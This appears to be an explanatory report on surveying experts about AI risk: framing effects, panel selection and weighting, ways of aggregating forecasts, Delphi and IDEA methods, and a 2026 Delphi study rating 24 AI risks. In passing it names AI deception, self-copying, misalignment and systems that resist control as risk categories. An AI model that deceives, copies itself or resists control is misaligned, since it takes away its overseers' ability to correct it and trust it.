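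People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not fall. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

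One result favours the critics, but it was probably due to chance. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. After correction for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. There was no drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

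These experiments are good evidence against distraction in individuals, at least in the few minutes after they read some headlines. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and they didn't test experts directly because the participants were members of the public. The data support Hoes's statement, quoted by University of Zurich news, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, but not much more.

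The critics' best reply is that rating risks doesn't require participants to choose between them. A participant can rate both extinction and bias highly, but a funder cannot spend the same grant money on both, and a parliament has time for only a limited number of bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted. It considers the questions of funding, regulatory attention and who sets the agenda still open, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

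*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers this institutional version, including the claim that talk of existential risk leads politicians to legislate for future systems. It finds the claims largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk. This is a fair answer to predictions of a fall, but attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the competition. Testing that would require comparing similar funders or legislatures that adopted different frames.

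Framing can also affect whom institutions consult, even if it distracts no one. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) imagines a society that defines AI safety as the prevention of catastrophic harm from future systems. When politicians there want advice on "AI safety", they consult experts according to how much they know about such harm. Specialists in present or smaller harms are left out of the deliberation, even though people are no less worried about those harms. Every organiser of a real discussion has to make a similar decision about which experts to invite.

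Another response is to join the two subjects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse, so work on the first also helps with the second. Similarly, one of Field's respondents said the top misconception was that catastrophe comes from rogue AI rather than from slow damage to society. This framing gives specialists in disinformation and specialists in loss of control a reason to talk to each other. Some critics may still refuse, because they think present suffering deserves attention whether or not it leads to a future catastrophe. The 2022 paper states a position but does not estimate how likely these links are or test whether the framing brings anyone together.

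### Asking for controversies instead of risks

An organiser can also leave risk out of the question. *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations in four countries that asked what the most controversial developments in AI research had been in the past ten years. Two further open questions asked for notable moments, publications or people, and for any other problems the organisers should consider. The aim was to find important controversies that the public debate had overlooked.

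| Country | Date | Invited | Replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Autumn 2021 | 250 | 53 |
| France | February 2023 | 69 | 19 |
| Germany | Spring 2023 | 124 | 35 |
| Canada | July 2023 | 136 | 20 |

The people invited worked on AI and society as researchers, policy specialists, activists, journalists or artists. The organisers found that this group hardly overlaps with computer scientists, so they consulted computer scientists separately.

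Surveillance and security came up most often, with 81 mentions, followed by ethics and social justice with 66, creativity and intellectual property with 38, and the power of states and companies with 34. These four topics made up nearly two-thirds of all topic mentions. Existential threats also came up, as part of a broader category of future risks and social harms that was not among the top four.

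This does not mean that the respondents thought extinction unlikely. A question about the past ten years gave them little reason to mention an event that hasn't happened, and the organisers deliberately chose people who study AI's effects on society. The results show what such people raise when asked about the past instead of the future. British and French respondents often named particular systems in particular places, while German respondents tended to offer conceptual critiques and Canadian ones were more general. Among technologies and incidents, respondents across the four countries most often raised large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the companies that make them. *Shifting AI controversies* (2023), a report by Shaping AI, the project that ran these consultations, notes that facial recognition in schools, streets and transport came first in the UK.

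Poletti and colleagues distinguish "deep" controversies, which have strong links to a few topics, from "wide" ones, which have weak links to many. Facial recognition was a deep controversy that involved particular police forces and campaign groups, and the UK's data protection regulator intervened in October 2021. Another was a French algorithm that scored welfare recipients for risk of fraud. Fifteen organisations challenged it in France's highest administrative court in 2024. Large language models were a wide controversy. In Britain in 2021 they had a strong link to only one topic, but in Canada in 2023 they were linked to ten, rarely through a specific incident.

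The researchers conclude that deep controversies are easier to control democratically because they involve an identifiable group of affected people and someone to hold responsible. The British and French cases fit that account. The broader claim, that debate shifted from deep to wide after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, is harder to establish because the only consultation before the release was also the only British one. The teams also recruited differently, with the French team, for instance, relying on Twitter. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of events and people may account for some of the differences between countries.

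In March 2023 the British team invited about 35 experts to a workshop in London, where small groups judged five of these controversies. *The Shape-Shifter*, by Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, describes how participants used cardboard strips and plasticine to show how relevant, solvable and local each one was, who took part and who held power. One case was an agreement under which British hospitals shared patient data with the AI company DeepMind. The group judged it a minor, local problem with an obvious remedy when they saw it as a breach of existing data-sharing standards, but a major problem that nobody knew how to fix when they saw it as private companies acquiring public data.

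People could agree on every fact of the DeepMind case and still disagree about whether anyone had solved it. The workshop group allowed both descriptions. Because the workshop had no comparison group, its results can't show that the exercise brought people closer to agreement than an ordinary conversation would have.

*Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism*, a preprint, argues that public engagement with AI, as seen in the media, is less a technical controversy than a displaced political conflict. If so, organisers who find a better controversy to discuss may still not address the underlying political conflict.

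### Tone and setting

The most direct evidence on tone comes from Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022. Field reports that machine-learning researchers preferred material written for them by their peers, with more technical content and less philosophy. In his own survey, respondents also rated Russell's excerpt highest of the four texts.

These preferences fit a distinction Field takes from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach to safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which starts from very advanced systems and reasons back. Inviting engineers to an engineering discussion may well attract more of them, but people can like a text without being persuaded by it. Field's respondents liked Russell's excerpt best, yet it did not shift their views significantly more than a news article did. With an engineering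 frame, a group may also discuss only the failures of current systems, agree on all of them, and never reach the dispute about systems that resist control.

Vivid stories can draw more attention to a risk than it warrants. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this does not make the scenarios they describe the greatest risk.

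Evidence on how labels affect engagement is mostly anecdotal. When Hoes announced the headline experiments on social media, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepted her finding, which suited its argument, but called the phrase totally inappropriate. A reader whose argument the finding did not suit might have stopped reading at the phrase.

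Advice to avoid camp names, use technical language, or put present and future harms on one agenda is therefore plausible but largely untested on experts. Organisers could run a test without much difficulty by inviting machine-learning researchers to the same discussion under two randomly assigned titles, one about reliable engineering and one about human survival. Participants would give private estimates before and after the discussion. They would also divide a fixed research budget between present and future harms, which would address the critics' point about rating scales. Organisers would need to record who declined under each title, in case one title keeps sceptics away.

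## Who is asked and how their answers are combined

A survey's median can depend on which experts reply, even if their opinions stay the same. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 AI researchers, half of whom would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and half at 1 percent. If 15 percent of the worried half and 5 percent of the unworried half reply, the organiser receives 75 answers of 20 percent and 25 of 1 percent, so the median is 20 percent. If the reply rates were reversed, the median would be 1 percent.

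### How people end up on a panel

Reply rates vary with opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which experts on theoretical AI were more likely both to reply and to worry about AI's effects.

An open call for volunteers probably skews the sample further towards people who are worried about AI, since researchers who find talk of catastrophe silly are unlikely to volunteer. But self-selection doesn't always favour the worried. Staff at AI companies, who may know the most about the newest systems, may be too busy to answer.

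Murphy and colleagues let invitees recommend others, which added 172 people to the invitation list. Recommendations reach people who would ignore an email from a stranger, but they also tend to bring in the recommender's colleagues, who may have read the same papers and reached the same conclusions. Each recommended person had to meet a standard such as 1,000 academic citations. The requirement excluded only seven of those who enrolled, and a citation count can't correct for shared opinions.

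Roughly half the experts dropped out of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The final expert figures therefore reflect only the experts who finished.

The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks had 272 experts from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A panel this large reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for bias if worried people in every country are more likely to reply.

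### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. About once a month, panellists answer five or six forecasting questions and write down their reasons. The institute pays experts up to $2,000 a year and offers prizes for accuracy. It wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes.

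| Group | On the organisers' lists | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |

The shares for industry and policy may understate the response rates, because the organisers drew random samples from some of the longer lists. The expert rows total 280 people, but Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one survey. Referrals probably explain much of the difference.

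Nearly every superforecaster accepted the invitation, but most experts did not, so selection at that stage is mainly a problem for the expert figures. The superforecasters were selected years earlier, when they chose to enter forecasting tournaments and did well.

Murphy and colleagues compared the experts who participated with everyone they had invited. The two groups had similar experience and citations, but 28 percent of participants had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 14 percent of invitees. They defined ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of leading AI labs made up only 8 percent of participants, compared with 18 percent of invitees.

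To correct for this, the organisers used raking, a method from opinion polling. They weighted the panellists so that the panel matched the invitation list on one characteristic, adjusted the weights for the next, and repeated the cycle until the panel roughly matched the list on all of them. A panellist with Effective Altruism ties counted as about half a person, and one from a leading lab as about two. After weighting, 12 percent of the panel had such ties and 16 percent came from leading labs, and the main results hardly changed.

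That is reassuring for the questions in the first three survey waves, which covered AI progress, science and adoption. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, where people with Effective Altruism ties are more likely to differ from everyone else. Weighting also corrects only for characteristics the organisers measured. Fewer than thirty of the invited lab employees replied, and if they were unusually cautious, counting their answers twice would double the error this introduced.

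Drop-out among experts was 23 percent after the first wave and 4 percent after the second. Unlike one-off surveys, the panel lets the organisers compare the same people's answers over time, so changes in membership don't affect the comparison. In spring 2026 they repeated a question about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

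### How the groups differ

In the first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts. But individual panellists disagreed a great deal. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10 percent. An organiser could therefore change the mix of professions without changing the result much, but choosing people by their opinions, even unintentionally, would change it far more.

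The panel gave its most recent timeline forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when.

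| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| If so, median year | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century. An expert who held exactly the median views would put the chance of that at 80 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of that, or 40 percent. The experts' 75 percent point, under the same assumption, was 2065, so she would give AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by then. Her estimate would therefore pass 50 percent sometime between 2050 and 2065.

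The question is also about what panellists will say, like the scenario question that the institute had to reword. A comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* defends this format on the grounds that asking people about others' answers can make them more truthful, because they feel less pressure to give a respectable answer.

Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do on every question. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. All three dates may have been too late, since by November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI forecasters equalled or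 beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, including those in ForecastBench.

### Who had been right by 2025

AI researchers know the technology but may have no skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have that skill, but they earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that each group of experts on AGI has different weaknesses. Past forecasts can show how much these weaknesses matter.

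The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the groups in 2025. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, so a higher figure means a better forecast.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
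|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but the superforecasters were more accurate on the climate questions. The results therefore don't clearly favour listening to the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' forecast was sixty times the actual amount and the superforecasters' was thirty-two times. The experts may simply have expected faster technological progress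 in general, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

The institute also checked whether people with more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so an organiser can't use short-run accuracy to decide between the worried and the sceptical. But the test was weak, because only 38 questions had resolved and few were about AI. A connection could still appear when the next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

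### From many answers to one

The method used to combine experts' answers on catastrophic risk can matter more than anything the experts say to one another. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk mentioned earlier, sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the concerned group put it at 20 percent. If each camp counts as one answer, the arithmetic mean is about 10 percent.

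The geometric mean of odds takes three steps.

1. Turn each probability into odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't. For the sceptics this is 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012. For the concerned group it is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root (with three answers, the cube root, and so on). The result is about 0.0173.
3. Turn this back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself. 0.0173/1.0173 is about 1.7 percent.

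The same two answers combine to 10 percent with the arithmetic mean or 1.7 percent with the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one camp has the correct figure and each is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks each camp has part of the evidence and has weighed it differently.

The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether forecasts are combined before or after people update on new evidence. Suppose an accident should triple everyone's odds. The sceptics move to 0.36 percent and the concerned group to 43 percent, so their arithmetic mean becomes 21.6 percent. Tripling the odds of the original arithmetic mean, 10 percent, gives 25 percent instead. With the geometric mean, both calculations give 4.9 percent.

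The weakness of the geometric mean is that very small answers influence it heavily, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12 percent, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7 percent to 0.05 percent. Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe the risk is one in 800 or one in a million, and the answer format affects which they write.

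The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. It does not depend on how extreme the other answers are, so a careless zero or a protest answer of 100 percent has little effect on it. In a panel with two camps, though, the median is the view of the larger one. The next table shows a panel of 21 people who each hold one of the two views.

| Sceptics (0.12%) | Concerned (20%) | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
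|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 0.12% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 11 | 10 | 0.12% | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 11 | 20% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 14 | 20% | 13.4% | 4.0% |

Replacing three sceptics with three concerned members, from the first row to the second, leaves the median unchanged. Replacing one more multiplies it by about 167. A newspaper would report this jump as a collapse of confidence, though the cause might be one sceptic's absence.

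Opinions on AI risk are usually more spread out than this, so real medians jump less. There is also some evidence in favour of the median, though only from short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament the median was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

LEAP mostly reports medians, but it uses averages when people divide 100 percent among several scenarios, because the medians may not add up to 100. For example, if three people answer 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each scenario is 30 percent, for a total of 90.

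### Cooke's classical model

All of these methods give a well-informed expert and a poorly informed one the same weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, weights experts by their performance. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), the organisers treat experts as statistical hypotheses and test them against data.

The data come from test questions with known answers, like the seed questions in the Campylobacter study. For each question, an expert gives three numbers such that she thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the first, a 50 percent chance of being below the second, and a 95 percent chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain the true value 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. With 20 questions, a perfect record would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in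 the four bins.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits those percentages. With N questions, s for the share of true values that fell in a bin and p for the share that should have, the organisers calculate

T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

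They then use a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability of a T at least this large if the expert's percentages were right and the questions were independent. This probability is the calibration score, which is close to 1 for a good record and close to 0 for a poor one.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The organisers take the smallest range that contains the true value and every expert's numbers, and extend it by 10 percent at each end. With r for the share of this range that a bin covers, the information score is

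I = the sum over the four bins of p × ln(p/r), averaged over the questions

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all.

Suppose three experts answer 20 questions, each with a range from 0 to 100. Each expert's middle number is always 50. Ann's outer numbers are 20 and 80, Carla's are 30 and 70, and Ben's are 40 and 60.

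| Expert | True values per bin | Calibration | Information | Weight without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 59% |
| Carla | 2, 7, 8, 3 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 39% |
| Ben | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 2% |

Ben is five times as informative as Ann, but eight of the 20 true values fell outside his ranges when only two should have, so he gets almost no weight. If Ann, Carla and Ben gave probabilities of 2, 10 and 30 percent for a serious accident, the weighted average would be about 6 percent, compared with 14 percent for a plain average. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove Ben altogether. Cooke's method chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

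### Does weighting by performance work?

Overconfidence like Ben's is common. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The performance-weighted combination was more accurate and more informative than the equally weighted one.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier comparisons of this kind for using the same formula, calibration times information, and the same test questions both to set the weights and to judge the result. This overlap could bias the comparison in favour of the weighted answers.

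Cross-validation addresses the second objection. Researchers set the weights using some of the test questions and score the result on the rest. When they used 80 percent of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* presents cross-validated results for 62 studies and also concludes that performance weighting is worthwhile. The first objection remains, because the score is still Cooke's own. Calleo cites Robert Clemen and Franco Flandoli and colleagues, who add that calibration is not a proper scoring rule (one under which experts do best by stating what they really believe) and that the weights depend on which test questions the organisers choose.

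Weighting experts equally avoids having to decide how much each one should count. Williams (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cites Bolger and Rowe's point that assigning weights introduces its own uncertainty. This uncertainty matters most when the weights are based on only a few test questions, because a couple of unlucky answers can remove most of a good expert's influence.

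Calleo's own criticism concerns questions that share a cause. If ten questions are about oil prices in the same year and a war breaks out, one surprise makes a good expert wrong ten times. In his simulations, a test that should wrongly reject 5 percent of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent. In three real studies with related questions, he estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the conclusions about individual experts depend on how one models the connection. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in his model, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent questions.

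### Test questions for a catastrophe

Organisers can write test questions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for several benchmarks with the results. The median forecast was about right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close for two others, and 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Experts could easily give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for scores like these.

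Such questions share a cause, though, which is the concern Calleo raises. If AI progress speeds up, most of the scores rise together, and an expert who did not predict the acceleration is wrong about all of them. The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament may therefore amount to only one or two independent tests of the experts and superforecasters.

Predicting benchmark scores also doesn't test some of what the experts disagree about. The 2026 panellists who disagreed about catastrophe disagreed partly about how governments would react to smaller disasters. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that skill at technical forecasting doesn't carry over well to politics. His main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay whose technical predictions mostly held up but whose political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is a single case, but it is a reason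 not to give an expert's view on extinction extra weight because she correctly predicted a score on a mathematics benchmark.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Suppose one expert thinks that each of 100 unrelated disasters has a 0.12 percent chance of happening, another thinks the chance is 1 percent, and none of the disasters happens. The second expert could still be right, since her estimate implies a 37 percent chance that none would happen. Organisers would need several hundred independent questions to tell the two apart, and experts have limited patience for answering them. An AI forecaster could answer that many, but Astral Codex Ten lists as an open problem how much worse such systems do on less ordinary questions.

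The most useful test questions would probably concern the intermediate steps on which the two sides disagree. Organisers could ask how many days a developer will take to report its next serious accident to a regulator, or how many countries will change their laws within a year of the accident. A good record on such questions would be a reason to trust an expert's account of how institutions respond to small failures, but it would not test her belief that they would respond in time to a large one.

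## Anonymous rounds with feedback: the Delphi method

In the Delphi method, experts see the group's answers and reasons without names. They can then revise their own answers before these are combined into an average or a weighted score.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organisation, reported the original experiment in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). They asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

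Nobody knew the right number, so the experiment could show that the experts' estimates moved closer together but not that they became more accurate. Dalkey and Helmer also acknowledged that they had steered the experts somewhat by choosing which information to pass on.

### What each step is for

The steps below follow OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook. Each one counters a familiar problem with meetings.

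1. The organisers assemble a panel and send everyone the same questions. Because each expert answers alone, nobody can anchor on the first figure that someone says aloud.
2. The experts send back forecasts with reasons. A confident talker can fill most of a meeting, but on paper a quiet expert has the same space.
3. The organisers summarise the answers and return them without names. A panellist can't defer to a famous professor if she doesn't know which comment is his.
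4. The experts review their forecasts in private. Someone who has defended a figure in public may stick to it to save face, but a private change costs her nothing.
5. The organisers combine the final answers, usually by averaging. Nobody has to wear the others down until they accept a joint figure.

Anonymity removes the pressure from particular people, but a chart of the group's answers still shows an expert that she is on her own.

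The results also depend on the rule for stopping. In the procedure OTexts describes, organisers may repeat the feedback until the panel reaches a satisfactory level of consensus. Most studies finished under that rule will report agreement, because the organisers continue until they have it. They can avoid this problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance, or by using a variant called the policy Delphi, in which they use the rounds to explore conflicts between positions rather than reduce them.

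### More accurate, or only closer together?

Suppose five experts estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and answer 90, 110, 200, 300 and 400. The median is 200. If the organisers send back only the median and everyone moves halfway towards it, the answers become 145, 155, 200, 250 and 300, and the median is still 200.

Suppose instead that the first two experts explain their reasoning and keep their figures, while the other three move halfway towards 100. The answers become 90, 110, 150, 200 and 250, with a median of 150. The range has shrunk from 310 to about 160 in both cases, but the error has fallen only in the second. Readers who see only the change in range can't tell which of the two happened.

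Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) offers principles for running a Delphi panel. Their 1999 review covered experiments that compared Delphi groups with other ways of getting judgments from similar people. In twelve studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of estimates from people who had never interacted, while in two they were less accurate and in two equally accurate. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, but had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

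The movement tends to improve accuracy, at least on questions with checkable answers. Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, which is very different from asking experts about AI catastrophe. The usual explanation is that people who know less change their answers more. That requires people to have some idea of how much they know, which they may lack on a question where they get no feedback from real outcomes.

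The kind of feedback seems to matter too. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people changed their forecasts less when they saw others' reasons than when they saw only numbers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

Numbers alone can move people's ratings, even when the numbers are false. In 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant ran a Delphi on goals for teacher education and gave participants false feedback about one goal. The participants had rated it low, but after being told that the group had rated it highly, they rated it well above average. Harold Sackman, who worked at RAND himself, argued in *Delphi Critique* (1975) that the whole method was unsound, that its users ignored the normal standards for questionnaires and samples, and that the agreement they reported was specious. The later experiments on accuracy fairly answer the broadest version of this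 charge, but they don't address studies that report convergence on a question nobody can check.

### The IDEA protocol

A newer procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), keeps answers private but lets experts talk to each other. Victoria Hemming and colleagues describe it in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (2018).

Each expert first investigates the question alone. For a quantity, such as the number of serious AI accidents that companies will report next year, she gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies in the range. She might answer 10, 60 and 25, with 80 percent confidence. Asking for the extremes before the best guess discourages people from settling on a number and drawing a narrow range around it.

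The experts then see one another's estimates under code names and discuss them directly, in a meeting or online, with a facilitator. They compare evidence and check whether they have read the question the same way. Afterwards each expert makes a second, final estimate in private, and the organisers average the results.

IDEA therefore has one round of revision instead of a series, and nobody asks the group to agree. Direct discussion should resolve misunderstandings much faster than written comments exchanged a month apart. But it also restores some influence to confident and senior people, whom a good facilitator has to restrain. The ultrafine-particle study followed a similar order.

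### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a conventional three-round Delphi to compare AI risks with one another. The researchers ran it by online questionnaire in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the results.

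To qualify, an expert needed either two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Nearly half of those who gave an affiliation worked at universities, and only nine people worked at leading AI companies. The risks came from an existing list of 24, which included toxic content, fraud and misaligned AI. Experts rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

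In the second and third rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings together with its anonymous comments, in full and in summary. The questionnaire already contained their earlier answers. This saved time, but an expert who skipped a question kept her old rating, whether or not she had reconsidered it.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risk. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

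| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
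| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study.

### The main probabilities

Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed at 5 percent or more. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity on the scale of 1 to 5, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

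| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | 5–10% |

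"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether a person or an AI uses them. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers release unsafe systems. The other two risks that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations were environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts might be from the truth. For false information, the interval runs from below 10 percent to well above it, so the count of 18 out of 24 could easily have been slightly different. Saeri and colleagues call the 10 percent line a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

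They also warn against adding up the risks. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. But one event, such as a cyberattack by a misaligned system, could fall into several categories, and the experts never estimated the combined chance.

The severity scores can hide large differences in how likely experts think catastrophe is. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, each score is calculated by multiplying each severity level's number by its probability and adding the results. An expert who is certain of substantial harm scores a risk at 3, and so does one who thinks it equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic. AI misalignment does not appear in the table of five, although its chance of catastrophe under business as usual was about 17 percent, higher than the figure for false information.

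### A rule for agreement

The experts also rated seven kinds of actor on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. The actors included developers, governments and regulators, users, and members of the public affected by AI. For these ratings, made on scales of 1 to 5, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90 percent of the experts being within one point of the median and more than 60 percent choosing the median itself.

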